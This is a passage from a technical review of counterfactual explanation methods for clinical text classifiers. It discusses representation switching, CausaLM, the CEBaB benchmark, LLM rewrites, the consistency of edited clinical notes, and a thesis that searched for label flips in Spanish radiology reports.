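For example, suppose a representation has only two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Women's notes average (3, 2) and men's average (1, 2), so $h_1$ encodes the patient's sex. It also tends to rise with $h_2$ in both groups, and the regression predicts $h_1$ to be $2 + 0.5h_2$ for women and $0.5h_2$ for men. One woman's note has the representation (3.4, 4). The final layer computes the score $h_1 + 0.5h_2 - 4.5$, which is 0.9, or "high risk". For a man with the same $h_2$, the expected $h_1$ is 2. The switched representation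 is therefore (2, 4), with a score of −0.5, or "low risk".

The drop of 1.4 reflects both sex and this patient's difference from the average woman. The average woman with a second number of 4 would have a first number of 4 and a score of 1.5, so going from the average woman to the average man would lower the score by 2. This patient's first number was 0.6 below that average for reasons specific to her, and the formula discards that difference. Lemberger and Saillenfest also tried adding random variation to the replaced component but found no significant improvement.

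### Comparison with rewritten texts

To test the method, Lemberger and Saillenfest generated 40,000 two-sentence texts from templates. Each text describes a person in one of five moods, and an adjective alone determines the mood. Changing "Heidi" and "her" to "Hugh" and "him" gives a genuine counterfactual with the other gender. They trained one mood classifier on balanced data and another on skewed data, in which 80 per cent of the joyful texts but only 20 per cent of the others were about women. They did the same for race, using first names common in three groups.

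In the table, the "shift" is half the sum of the absolute changes in the five probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The last column gives the average distance between the predictions for the switched representation and those for the rewritten text.

| Concept and training data | Same label as the rewritten text | Shift from rewriting the text | Shift from switching the representation | Distance between the two |
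|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 83% | 0.159 | 0.013 | 0.158 |
| Gender, skewed | 72% | 0.225 | 0.280 | 0.237 |
| Race, balanced | 83% | 0.161 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Race, skewed | 74% | 0.192 | 0.211 | 0.228 |

The third and last columns give a reason to doubt the switch, despite agreement on 72 to 83 per cent of the labels. The shift from rewriting is the distance between the original prediction and the one for the rewritten text, so in all four cases the predictions made without the switch were about as close to those for the rewritten texts as the predictions made with it, or closer.

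With balanced data, altering the internal representation hardly affected the predictions, while rewriting the text changed them noticeably. This is probably because "Hugh" differs from "Heidi" in more than gender, and the final layer responds to some of the other differences. The small estimate may correctly indicate that the classifier makes no systematic use of gender, but it would still give the wrong answer to someone who wants to know whether a particular prediction depended on the name.

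Lemberger and Saillenfest attribute the errors with skewed data to a small share of the texts. They ranked the texts by how closely the two predictions matched and added them one by one. For gender, the correlation between the estimated and actual shifts stayed above 0.75 until they had included 66 per cent of the texts. But this ranking requires the rewritten texts, and a hospital would use the method because it didn't have them.

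The results were more encouraging for strong biases in real data. Lemberger and Saillenfest tested the method on short biographies of people in 28 occupations. Of the men whom the classifier correctly labeled "interior designer" after their gender was switched, 38 per cent had been labeled "architect" before the switch. The method also recovered 8 of the 10 most biased pairs of occupations that an earlier study had found by swapping gendered words.

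### Training a model to forget a concept

In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) retrain the language model until its representations no longer encode the concept. They had clinical notes in mind, among other texts, because rewriting a note by hand in a different writing style would be hard.

BERT originally learned by filling in masked words and by judging whether one sentence follows another. Feder and colleagues continue this training and add two tasks, one for the concept to forget and one for a related concept to keep:

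$$L = L_{\text{mask}} + L_{\text{next}} + L_{\text{keep}} - \lambda L_{\text{forget}}$$

A small detector learns to recognize the unwanted concept from the representation. Because of the minus sign, the rest of the network learns to make the detector fail, while $L_{\text{keep}}$ preserves the other concept. To study chest pain, for example, one might train the network to forget it but keep breathlessness, because the two symptoms often occur together and forgetting one could damage the other.

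Feder and colleagues then train a new classifier on the altered representations and compare its probabilities, $p'$, with those of the original classifier, $p$:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{l} \left| p_l(x_i) - p'_l(x_i) \right|$$

If the probability of "high risk" falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and that of "low risk" rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the effect for that note is 0.4.

They checked the estimates against texts they had actually changed by deleting adjectives from reviews or swapping names in template sentences. The table includes a simpler method that removes the concept by projection without protecting any other concept.

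| Concept and training data | True effect | CausaLM | Simple removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | – |
| Gender, balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Race, balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race, skewed | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates were much closer to the true effects than those from simply removing the concept, which probably removed other information too. But in the balanced race experiment, its estimate was still three times the true effect. Retraining may shift the predictions slightly by itself, and these shifts can't cancel out because the estimate uses absolute differences.

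A larger concern for faithfulness is that $p'$ comes from a different classifier. Because it can't use chest pain, the new classifier may learn to rely more on breathlessness than the hospital's classifier does. Lemberger and Saillenfest avoid this problem by keeping the original final layer.

### Chest pain in DDXPlus

Jordan and Shetty (2025), in *Quantifying Symptom Causality in Clinical Decision Making*, proposed using CausaLM on clinical notes and tested it on DDXPlus, a collection of more than a million structured records of symptoms, medical history and diagnoses. They converted the records into dialogue, marked those containing words such as "chest", and trained BERT on 65,000 of them to remove information about chest pain from its internal representation. On 15,000 test cases, the estimated effect of chest pain on the predicted probability was 0.27 for bronchitis, 0.21 for anemia,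 0.12 for myasthenia gravis (a disease that weakens the muscles) and 0.0001 for bronchiolitis.

I wouldn't rely on these figures. The detector's loss fell from 0.627 to 0.53 during training, so its guesses improved, perhaps only because it learned how common chest pain is in the data. Jordan and Shetty take the drop as a sign that the model had not become better at recognizing chest pain, but it doesn't show that the representation lost the concept. They also left out the task that preserves a related concept, "to maintain simplicity", so the training may have damaged information about other symptoms. That could explain the surprising result for myasthenia gravis, which they present as a possible discovery about the model.

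They didn't compare the estimates with a known answer either, although their data would have allowed it. They could have deleted chest pain from a structured record, converted the record into dialogue again, and run the ordinary classifier on both versions.

### Checking against human rewrites

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, built a dataset for this kind of check. They paid people to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise) to good, bad or not mentioned. The dataset has 15,089 texts in total. Five other people checked each edit, and in 99 per cent of cases the majority agreed that it had made the intended change. Five people also gave each text a star rating.

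The difference between a classifier's predictions for the original and the edited review is the effect that an explanation should predict. For instance, turning bad service into good raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average and those of a BERT classifier by 1.42, so the classifier gives service more weight than people do. The error of an explanation method is the average distance between the effect it predicts, $\hat e$, and the actual one:

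$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N} \sum \big\lVert \big(f(x') - f(x)\big) - \hat{e} \,\big\rVert$$

Here $f$ returns the five probabilities and $x'$ is the human edit. These answers contain some noise, because two people may make the same change in different words. Most such pairs of edits were within one star of each other.

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, used the same reviews to test two ways of replacing the human editors. The first prompts a language model to change one aspect of a review and hold the others fixed. The second, matching, looks for an existing review that has the new value of that aspect and is otherwise similar. For matching, they trained an embedding model on ChatGPT's rewrites so that a review lies close to its own counterfactuals.

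The table compares errors for BERT classifiers that predict the star rating, using straight-line distance. Lower is better.

| Method | Error | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | Abraham and colleagues |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | Abraham and colleagues |
| Random review with the right aspect labels | 0.81 | All three studies |
| Switched representation | 0.71 | Lemberger and Saillenfest |
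| Learned matching | 0.70 | Gat and colleagues |
| ChatGPT rewrite, no examples | 0.47 | Gat and colleagues |
| T5 rewrite, trained on human edits | 0.42 | Gat and colleagues |

The three studies trained their own classifiers and averaged the errors differently, but picking a random review with the right labels scored 0.81 in all of them, so large differences should be meaningful. CausaLM did little better than this random choice, though it was at a disadvantage because it can only remove an aspect, and many of the edits turn bad into good or the reverse. The switched representation did better than CausaLM, and rewriting the words did far better than either.

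Gat and colleagues measured each method's average error across five classifiers and three distance measures. The error was 0.28 to 0.32 for rewriting, 0.52 for learned matching, 0.58 for a random review with the right labels, and 0.66 for any random review with the new value of the aspect. Averaging over ten rewrites or matches reduced the error of every method. Matching is up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting, but it needs a large collection of texts, which for a hospital would be other patients' notes.

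With these rewrites, the tester chooses the change in advance and observes the classifier's output, so the language model doesn't have to predict which edit would flip the label.

Gat and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for explanations, called order-faithfulness. If an explanation ranks sex above heart rate, changing the sex must affect the classifier more, on average, than changing the heart rate. They prove that counterfactual methods meet this standard if the average prediction for the approximate counterfactuals equals the average prediction for texts in which the concept really had changed. Methods that rely only on correlations can fail to meet it because of a hidden common cause.

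A newer benchmark, *LIBERTy* (2026), includes disease detection. It starts from an explicit causal model of how each text arises, so changing one concept also changes whatever depends on it before a language model writes the counterfactual text. Tests of many explanation methods on five models showed substantial room for improvement.

### Concepts that occur together

Concepts are harder to separate in clinical notes than in restaurant reviews, which can praise the food and criticize the service. Suppose a note's representation is two numbers, the first 1 if the note mentions heart failure and 0 if it doesn't, and the second the same for diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Diuretics appear in 90 per cent of the notes that mention heart failure and 10 per cent of the others, so the average representations of the two groups are (1, 0.9) and (0, 0.1). The direction for heart failure is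 the difference between these averages, (1, 0.8), which is partly a direction for diuretics.

A note that mentions both heart failure and diuretics is represented as (1, 1). Removing heart failure with Lemberger and Saillenfest's formula gives (0, 0.2), which removes most of the diuretics value as well. If the final layer responds only to diuretics, its score will change substantially, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that it uses heart failure.

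Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. A patient without heart failure probably wouldn't be taking diuretics, so (0, 0.2) is a reasonable guess at how the classifier would represent the note of a similar patient without the disease. But it is the wrong comparison for testing whether the classifier responds to the diagnosis itself. With CausaLM, one could name diuretics as a concept to keep, but Feder and colleagues acknowledge that the training may still affect related concepts that weren't named.

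Both methods also need a large number of notes labeled for the concept, so they can only test concepts that someone already suspects the classifier uses. If a classifier relies on the name of the ward and nobody thought to label wards, neither method will reveal this, but a search over words might find it by chance.

### Turning the numbers back into text

A doctor can't read the 768 numbers in an altered representation, and the reverting test doesn't apply to them in its usual form, because there is no list of changed words to restore. The obvious remedy is to convert the representation into text. For single words, Lemberger and Saillenfest looked for the nearest embedding among 150,000. When they switched the gender, "bridesmaids" became "groomsmen" and "king" became "queen", but "hairstyle" became "goatee" and "feminist" became "marxist". These are favorable cases, because they had chosen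 words with obvious associations with one gender.

Converting an altered representation back into a whole sentence requires a trained inverter. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) describes one in which a language model first generates a draft from the altered representation. The program then computes the draft's representation, and a second language model revises the draft using the difference between the two representations. Repeating this step brings the draft's representation closer to the intended one.

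*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) examines what a language model would have written if someone had altered its internal state. It treats the model as a system of equations with random inputs. Keeping the random inputs that fit the original text and changing only the model gives a counterfactual of that particular text, rather than just another text from the altered model. This method is more useful for explaining models that write clinical notes than models that classify them.

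Turning the altered representation back into text can introduce errors. For example, the inverter may fail to restore a drug dose, since a long note has far more detail than a short list of numbers can easily hold. The new note may therefore not get the label that the final layer predicted for the altered representation, so someone has to run the whole classifier on the note to check. If the label does flip, the note is an ordinary text counterfactual, and every word the inverter changed needs the same checks as an edit from any other generator.

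## What a counterfactual clinical note must satisfy

A classifier can assign the target label to an edited note even if no real patient could fit the description. The admission note and scores in the example below are invented.

> 67-year-old woman with COPD, three days of fever and productive cough. Denies chest pain. T 39.1, HR 124, BP 88/52, RR 28, SpO2 89% on room air. Hypotensive and confused, crackles at right base. WBC 19.4, lactate 4.6. CXR: RLL consolidation. Impression: septic shock 2/2 pneumonia. Given 2 L IV fluids and ceftriaxone; norepinephrine started for persistent hypotension. Plan: admit to ICU, repeat lactate in two hours.

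The woman has a chronic lung disease (COPD) and now pneumonia. The infection has lowered her blood pressure (BP) so far that her organs get too little blood, which is called septic shock. This raises the level of lactate in the blood. Norepinephrine is a drug that raises blood pressure.

Suppose a classifier puts her risk of death at 0.81. Changing the blood pressure to a normal 116/74 lowers the risk to 0.44 and flips the label. The edit replaces only one of the note's 67 words, but the note now contradicts itself. It still describes her as hypotensive, meaning that she has low blood pressure, and records that her doctor has started a drug to treat it.

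One way to repair the note is to describe a healthier patient, who is alert, has a lactate of 1.4 and a diagnosis of plain pneumonia, and gets an antibiotic and a bed on an ordinary ward. The other way is to keep her just as ill and attribute her normal blood pressure to a drug, by writing "BP 116/74 on norepinephrine" and "hypotensive on arrival".

| Version | Words changed | Normalized edit distance | Consistent? | Risk | Label |
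|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0.81 | High |
| Blood pressure only | 1 | 0.01 | No | 0.44 | Low |
| Healthier patient | 24 | 0.36 | Yes | 0.09 | Low |
| Same patient, treated | 5 | 0.07 | Yes | 0.77 | High |

The two repaired notes have the same blood pressure and opposite labels. A search for the nearest counterfactual returns the contradictory note. If the note must also be consistent, the search has to change 24 words, and a doctor can't tell which of them mattered. The reverting test has to treat the related changes as one part of the edit, so the explanation becomes "the signs of shock, taken together, mattered" instead of "the blood pressure mattered".

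### Deciding what else should change

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, use a rule from causal modeling to decide what must stay fixed:

$$V_j^{\text{do}(A=a')}(u) = V_j(u) \quad \text{unless } V_j \text{ is } A \text{ itself or an effect of } A$$

Here $A$ is the fact being changed, $a'$ is its new value, $u$ is the patient's background and $V_j$ is any fact in the case. If $A$ is the blood pressure, changing it leaves the COPD, fever and lung infection as they were. The confusion, lactate, norepinephrine and intensive care admission may change, because low blood pressure contributed to all of them.

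The rule is less helpful if the edit starts with the lactate. A high lactate is mainly an effect of shock, so lowering it leaves the blood pressure at 88/52. The note then describes a patient in apparent shock with a normal lactate, which is possible but would make a doctor begin to doubt the shock. Revising the note to reflect that doubt would mean changing a cause to fit its effect, which the rule doesn't allow.

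Language models can make coordinated changes to a record, though not reliably. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, a 2026 paper on matching patients to clinical trials, a language model rewrote patient records so that the stated reasons for excluding a patient no longer applied. A second model checked whether each rewrite was coherent and realistic. A clinician audited a sample and judged roughly 80 per cent of the changes valid. The records were synthetic, and many were much shorter than hospital notes.

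Notes written from scratch have similar faults. For *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025), two physicians each reviewed 20 generated notes for clinical problems. One found none in 45 per cent of the notes. The problems they reported included conflicting medications.

Checking consistency automatically is also difficult. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) uses a language model to score documents on nine points, including whether the facts agree, the dates fit and the course of care makes sense. These criteria are sensible, but such judges can be lenient. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a medical language model was asked to make the smallest realistic change to a question about a dose of heparin, a blood thinner. It doubled the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, and an automated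 judge rated the plausibility of the change 4 out of 5. Many people weigh 100 kilograms, but doubling this patient's weight is not a small change.

### Long and repetitive notes

Real notes are much longer than the invented one. In *TT-XAI*, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) used 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones. They trained ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, to predict whether a patient's stay was longer than the median. The summaries often exceeded 6,000 tokens, but they gave the model at most 1,024 tokens of each.

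If a classifier's input is cut off after 1,024 tokens, inserting ten tokens near the top of a long note pushes ten others past the cut-off, so the label may flip because of the lost words rather than the inserted ones. The cut-off can also leave the edited note inconsistent. The same blood pressure may appear in the history, the examination and the closing summary. If the summary falls after the cut-off, a search guided by the classifier may leave the old value there, because changing it would not affect the prediction.

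Real records also contain contradictions, partly because doctors copy text from earlier notes, so a contradiction doesn't prove that a note is artificial. But if an edit introduces a contradiction and flips the label, the contradiction itself may have caused the flip.

A counterfactual note should also keep the untidiness of the original. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) can add typos, abbreviations and staff sign-offs to make its notes more realistic. A generator that corrects these features while changing a finding makes extra edits unrelated to the patient, and the classifier may respond to them.

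### Confident predictions from broken text

In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) tested how LIME behaves on clinical text, using the same 467 summaries and the same kind of classifier. For one test they wrote an artificial note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease who arrives with chest pain and breathlessness. LIME produced 500 variants of the note by masking random sets of tokens.

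Of these variants, 86 (17.2 per cent) had a predicted probability above 0.75 for a long stay, and some of them had only ten tokens left. One variant that scored 0.778 ended with "presented with pain. Vitals. Labs: CK-. : for nitroglycerin".

Miok and colleagues don't report a score for the intact note, so it is unclear how much the damage changed the prediction. The classifier had also trained only on kidney-stone patients, so even the intact note was unlike its training data. Its scores deserve limited trust in any case, because in *TT-XAI* ModernBERT was right about 67 per cent of the time with 1,024 tokens, and always answering "long" would have been right 53 per cent of the time.

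A high score for a fragment isn't necessarily a mistake, either. This one still mentions diabetes, a chronic disease and a heart drug, so a person might also guess a long stay. ModernBERT evidently doesn't need grammatical sentences to make a prediction, since *TT-XAI* found that it did better on lists of key phrases than on the original text, with an accuracy of 74 per cent at 512 tokens against 64 per cent.

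That is a problem for any search that relies on the score alone. A two-label classifier must divide its probability between the labels for any input, and this one had no broken notes in its training data from which to learn to give less confident scores. A program that deletes words until the label flips can therefore end with an incoherent fragment and count it as a valid counterfactual. Methods that use LIME to choose which words to edit have the same weakness indirectly, because LIME fits its linear model to variants of the note with words deleted.

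The search needs a separate check on the text. A suitable kind is used in Gilo and Markovitch's program, which rejects versions much less predictable than the original. A fixed limit on perplexity would work less well, since a general language model may also assign low probability to an unedited note full of shorthand.

Miok and colleagues also removed LIME's ten top-ranked tokens one at a time from 20 real summaries. The first one or two removals usually lowered the classifier's confidence sharply, and removals after the third or fourth made little difference. So a few words may be enough to change a prediction even in a long summary, although deleting them damages the text.

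### Terms, abbreviations and negation

The tokens that LIME ranked highest in those 20 summaries were often numbers, short words such as "and" or "no", and the underscores that replace identifying details. Filtering out such tokens moved medical words such as "pain" and "ureteral" up the ranking. But discarding "no" removes the word that marks a finding as absent.

Deleting "Denies" from "Denies chest pain" in the invented note gives the woman a symptom she doesn't have. Many medical terms also change meaning if an edit alters only part of them. "Chronic kidney disease" without "chronic" could be a sudden injury, and "septic shock" without "septic" could be due to blood loss. An editor should therefore treat each term, together with any negation that applies to it, as a unit.

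Abbreviations make these units harder to recognize. The "2/2" in the invented note means "secondary to", but a generator could take it for a date or a score. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. Writing out "RLL" as "right lower lobe" adds words without changing any fact about the patient.

### Changing one attribute of a text

Doctors also distinguish between "pneumonia", "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia last year", and a useful counterfactual might need to change one into another. In *Concept-Aware Learning Framework for Detecting Common Symptoms in Social Media Text*, Van Supranes, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked how well GPT-5 makes such changes by having it edit short, tweet-like posts about symptoms, one attribute at a time. GPT-5 also rated the results, and the researchers discarded every set of edits that contained a low rating.

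Two researchers with a background in language processing then read samples of the remaining texts. The last column shows how often an ordinary classifier, a version of RoBERTa, correctly labeled both texts in a pair that differed in that attribute.

| Attribute | Both raters recognized it | Classifier right about both texts |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery: partly or fully recovered | 98 of 100 | 8% |
| Timing: within the last day or earlier | 95 of 100 | 6% |
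| Uncertainty: doubtful or hypothetical | 74 of 100 | 13% |
| Evidence: symptom stated or implied | 73 of 100 | 84% if stated, 61% if implied |

At least one rater recognized the intended attribute in more than 90 of the 100 texts in every row, so some of the failures are probably borderline cases. Clinical notes should be harder to edit, because each change has to agree with the rest of the note. The healthier version of the invented note differs from the original in six places. If each of six edits independently had a 95 per cent chance of success, all six would succeed 74 per cent of the time. If the chance for each edit were 74 per cent, all six would succeed 16 per cent of the time.

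The classifier's results are more worrying than GPT-5's. It did well on the ordinary test set, with an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.87. But it mostly recognized the names of symptoms and ignored the context. For example, it still reported a headache when the post said the headache was "completely gone now". ClinicalBERT, which had trained on clinical text, did even worse than RoBERTa on these pairs.

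If a hospital's classifier had the same weakness, changing "has a fever" to "had a fever last month" would leave its label unchanged. The edit would be medically sensible but not a valid counterfactual, while deleting "fever" might change the label. A method that kept only realistic edits with the target label could miss this weakness, because it would discard the failed edit that reveals it.

### Numbers and fixed facts

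Replacing one number with another is a one-word edit, but its medical importance depends partly on thresholds. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll et al., 2025) tested language models by changing one vital sign or demographic fact at a time in notes from MIMIC-IV. Following clinical guidelines, it treats a heart rate of 51 to 90 as normal, 91 to 110 as high and anything above 110 as very high. A change from 90 to 91 therefore crosses a threshold and a change from 112 to 180 does not, although the second would alarm a doctor far more.

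Changing a threshold doesn't always affect treatment. In an example from *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), raising a blood pressure target from 130/80 to 135/85 wouldn't change how anyone manages the patient. Changing the potassium level at which a patient needs same-day emergency assessment would affect management.

Numbers must also be consistent with one another and with their units. *DeVisE* changes the upper and lower blood pressure values separately. Its "very low" range for the upper value is 1 to 70, so an edit to a reading of 120/80 can produce an impossible result, with the upper value below the lower one. The temperature of 39.1 in the invented note is in Celsius, so a generator that replaced it with 98.6, a normal temperature in Fahrenheit, would give the patient a temperature near the boiling point of water.

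Some facts about a patient can't change. In *Enhancing the Value of Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Learning*, Jia, McDermid and Habli (2021) explained a network that uses 25 measurements to predict whether a patient is ready to come off a ventilator. They used DiCE, a program that searches for several different counterfactuals. In all four counterfactuals for a 78-year-old woman, her age, sex and ethnicity stayed the same.

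Keeping these facts fixed makes sense if a doctor wants to know what could be different for this patient. But an auditor looking for discrimination needs a note in which only the patient's sex or ethnicity has changed. Changing either may require other edits, for instance if the patient's sex changes and the note mentions a pregnancy.

### Changing the record without changing the patient

The ventilator example also shows how a prediction can depend on what doctors have done. In one counterfactual, the predicted probability that the woman still needed the ventilator fell from 0.93 to 0.27. Jia and colleagues estimated that a different ventilator mode accounted for 0.38 of the fall and a lower pressure setting for 0.23. They estimated that small changes to her breathing rate and blood oxygen contributed almost nothing.

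Doctors choose these settings and reduce the support when they think a patient is recovering. The network may therefore have learned to predict readiness partly from the doctors' opinion of it. Changing the mode flips the prediction, but it wouldn't make the woman ready to breathe alone.

Clinical notes contain even more of the doctor's judgment. "Septic shock" is one doctor's diagnosis, and a more cautious colleague might have written "sepsis, watch blood pressure" about the same woman. The plan to repeat the lactate test in two hours also shows that her doctor was worried. Removing that plan might flip the label without changing the patient's condition, as in the earlier palliative care example.

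Han and colleagues use this distinction. In one example, they change the reason for a heart scan from concern about low oxygen to a routine checkup, but keep the scan's time and result the same. In another, they change the doctor and, with the doctor, the usual pattern of tests and care.

Missing information can also reflect a doctor's judgement. Of the *DeVisE* notes, 27 per cent had no temperature, and Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues point out that missing measurements may reflect clinical practice. Deleting a temperature of 39.1 therefore turns the woman into a patient whose temperature nobody wrote down, rather than a patient without a fever. The classifier may have learned that patients with no recorded temperature are usually less ill.

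### What physicians look for

Nagesh, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining a machine learning decision to physicians via counterfactuals*, based their requirements on how the doctors they worked with discussed decisions. A counterfactual should be plausible for a real patient, relevant to the decision and limited to a few changes. They studied time series of vital signs and left text for later work.

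The classifiers used 48 hours of measurements from MIMIC-III to predict whether a patient would need a ventilator, or a drug to raise blood pressure, within the next day. Three physicians judged counterfactuals from DiCE and from the researchers' own method, CF-VAE, without knowing which method had produced each one. CF-VAE uses an autoencoder trained on real patients, with penalties for missing the target label and for changing too much. Each percentage in the physicians' column is based on 30 judgements.

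| Method and prediction | Flip rate | Judged plausible and relevant |
|---|---|---|
| DiCE, blood pressure drug | 100% | 23% |
| CF-VAE, blood pressure drug | 85% | 73% |
| DiCE, ventilator | 100% | 40% |
| CF-VAE, ventilator | 90% | 60% |

DiCE flipped every prediction, but the physicians rejected most of its counterfactuals. One changed the patient's oxygen saturation from 98 to −98 per cent and the heart rate from 60 to −60. It was also irrelevant, because doctors give the drug for low blood pressure and the counterfactual did not change the blood pressure.

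Impossible values are easy to rule out, but requiring changes to be clinically relevant can make an explanation less faithful. Nagesh and colleagues give bilirubin, a measure of liver function, as an example of a value that shouldn't change in a counterfactual about ventilators. But if a classifier had wrongly learned to use bilirubin, a counterfactual that changed it would help reveal the mistake.

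Nagesh and colleagues also worried about giving busy physicians more graphs to read, and suggested translating each counterfactual into a plain sentence. For the invented note, the sentence could be "Without the signs of shock, the classifier would have predicted low risk". A doctor could read this faster than 24 scattered edits, but would still need the edited note to check whether the sentence was true.

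## Experiments on clinical text

Experiments on clinical text follow two designs. Some explain a single prediction by searching for an edit that flips it, as MiCE does with film reviews. Others make an edit chosen in advance, such as changing the heart rate, in many notes and measure how it affects the model's predictions.

### Searching for flips in radiology reports

*Counterfactual Explanations for Domain Specific NLP Systems*, a master's thesis by Benoit Cea (2026), provides the most direct test of a counterfactual search on real clinical text. Cea adapted MiCE to Spanish and tested it on 42,000 radiology reports from Chile. The classifier, a multilingual relative of BERT, labels each report separately for nodules (small round growths), condensation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and cysts. Its micro-F1 score, which pools the predictions for all three labels, was 0.87.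 Only 6 per cent of the test reports have the cyst label, compared with 42 per cent for nodules, so the score barely reflects how well the classifier identifies cysts.

A report can have several of these labels at once, so there is no single "other" label to aim for. Benoit Cea's program takes the most probable label and tries to reverse it. He also changed the way the program chooses which words to mask. MiCE starts with the words that have the largest gradients, whatever their sign. The new version ranks word $i$ by

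$$a_i = -\sum_j \frac{\partial p_Y}{\partial e_{ij}}$$

where $p_Y$ is the probability of the label and $e_{ij}$ are the numbers in the word's embedding. Suppose one word has the gradient (2, −1) and another has (−0.5, −0.5). By size, the program would mask the word with (2, −1) first. By the new formula the two words score −1 and 1, so the order reverses.

He ran the search on 1,000 test reports, varying the language of the target label at the front of the text (English or Spanish) and the measure the program used to pick the smallest edit. The measures were edit distance, embedding distance and MAUVE, a score of how closely one set of texts resembles another.

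| Label language and distance | Flip rate, standard ranking | Flip rate, reversed ranking | Perplexity, standard ranking | Perplexity, reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, edit distance | 85.6% | 99.7% | 347 | 334 |
| English, embeddings | 98.2% | 99.7% | 340 | 335 |
| English, MAUVE | 99.7% | 99.0% | 353 | 336 |
| Spanish, edit distance | 97.3% | 98.5% | 364 | 310 |
| Spanish, embeddings | 98.5% | 99.3% | 347 | 347 |
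| Spanish, MAUVE | 96.8% | 98.9% | 347 | 353 |

Benoit Cea considers the reversed ranking necessary for reports with several labels, citing a rise in flipped predictions from 85.6 to 99.7 per cent. The other five settings support him less strongly, because the standard ranking already flipped at least 96.8 per cent of predictions in each, and in one it did slightly better than the reversed ranking. He lacked the resources to repeat the experiment with different random seeds, so it is unclear whether the 14-point gap would appear again.

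It is also unclear why the new ranking helps. Under the formula, the program leaves the words that raise the label's probability until last when masking, and the thesis initially describes the method that way. But when discussing the results, the thesis attributes the improvement to masking those words first, which would be the natural way to remove a finding. The formula is a crude guide in any case, because it gives the effect of raising every number in a word's embedding by the same small amount, and replacing a word never does that.

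The edits made the reports less natural, raising their average perplexity from 166 to between 310 and 364. The same program raised the perplexity of film reviews less, from 256 to between 311 and 338. But a few badly garbled reports may account for much of the increase. In one setting, the average was 123 for a sample of 100 reports and 334 for the sample of 1,000. If 99 edited reports had a perplexity of 100 and one had 25,000, the average would be 349, so a median would have been more informative. Benoit Cea gives the size of the edits for film reviews but not for radiology reports, so readers cannot tell how much of a typical report the program rewrote.

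### What one edit changed

The thesis includes one edited radiology report. The edits changed the classifier's prediction from "no nodules" to "nodules", but many of them are unrelated to nodules.

| Original word | Replacement | What the sentence describes |
|---|---|---|
| *árbol* (tree) | *elemento* (element) | The windpipe and its branches |
| *bronquial* (bronchial) | *arquial* (not a word) | The windpipe and its branches |
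| *banda* (band) | *imagen* (image) | A scar in the right lung |
| *coronarios* (coronary) | *costarios* (not a word) | Calcium in the heart's arteries |
| *aórticas* (aortic) | *bandas a las malasticas* (meaningless) | Plaques in the aorta |

A radiologist would learn nothing about nodules from these changes, which may not have contributed to the flip. The reverting test would show whether they did.

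The report also describes several nodules and cites the numbers of the images that show them. An editing model has no access to the images, so these sentences presumably come from the radiologist. In that case the classifier either missed the nodules or had learned to detect only suspicious ones, which the report says have not appeared. Unlike the nonsense words, deleting that statement and running the classifier again would help to decide between the two explanations.

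The editing model is probably part of the problem, since it has only about 300 million parameters. Benoit Cea chose a small model so that laboratories without much computing power could use the method. A larger model would write better Spanish, though it could still change words that don't matter. He acknowledges that experts need to judge the edits, especially in medical reports, but no radiologist has done so.

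### Why coded records are easier

Counterfactuals have been easier to find for medical records that are not prose. Text style transfer rewrites a text in another style, for example turning a complaint into praise, while keeping the rest of the content. In 2021, researchers adapted it to the records of heart patients in intensive care. They represented each patient as a sequence of coded medical events and treated death and survival as the two styles.

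Lists of codes are easier to edit than notes because each code has one fixed meaning and is either present or absent. Editing a list can't break a sentence or leave a stray "denies" behind, and there are no abbreviations to misread. Measurements in a table are easier still. Small, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse*, explained a model that uses 22 values to predict whether a patient is ready to leave intensive care. Their search moves from the patient's values towards those of a patient who is ready, in steps that stay close to the values of real patients. Unlike two notes, two sets of heart rates and oxygen levels have a midpoint, and it usually describes a possible patient, which is why the search can move gradually from one patient to another.

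Edited lists of medical codes can also be hard to tell from real ones. For *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026), a licensed expert tried to distinguish 50 original records from 50 counterfactual ones, each a list of diagnoses, procedures and medications. The expert classified 45 per cent correctly, about as well as guessing would. This suggests that the counterfactuals are realistic, but a list gives a reader less to check than a note does. For example, a list that includes septic shock but no drug to raise blood pressure may be incomplete rather than edited.

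### Counterfactuals for exam questions

In *Beyond Accuracy*, six language models wrote counterfactuals for 150 questions from American medical licensing exams, which describe patients in a few tidy sentences of prose. After each model answered a question, the researchers gave it a different answer as a target and asked it to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct. The model then answered the altered question. The researchers counted a counterfactual as valid if the model's answer changed to the target and an automated judge considered the change plausible and limited.

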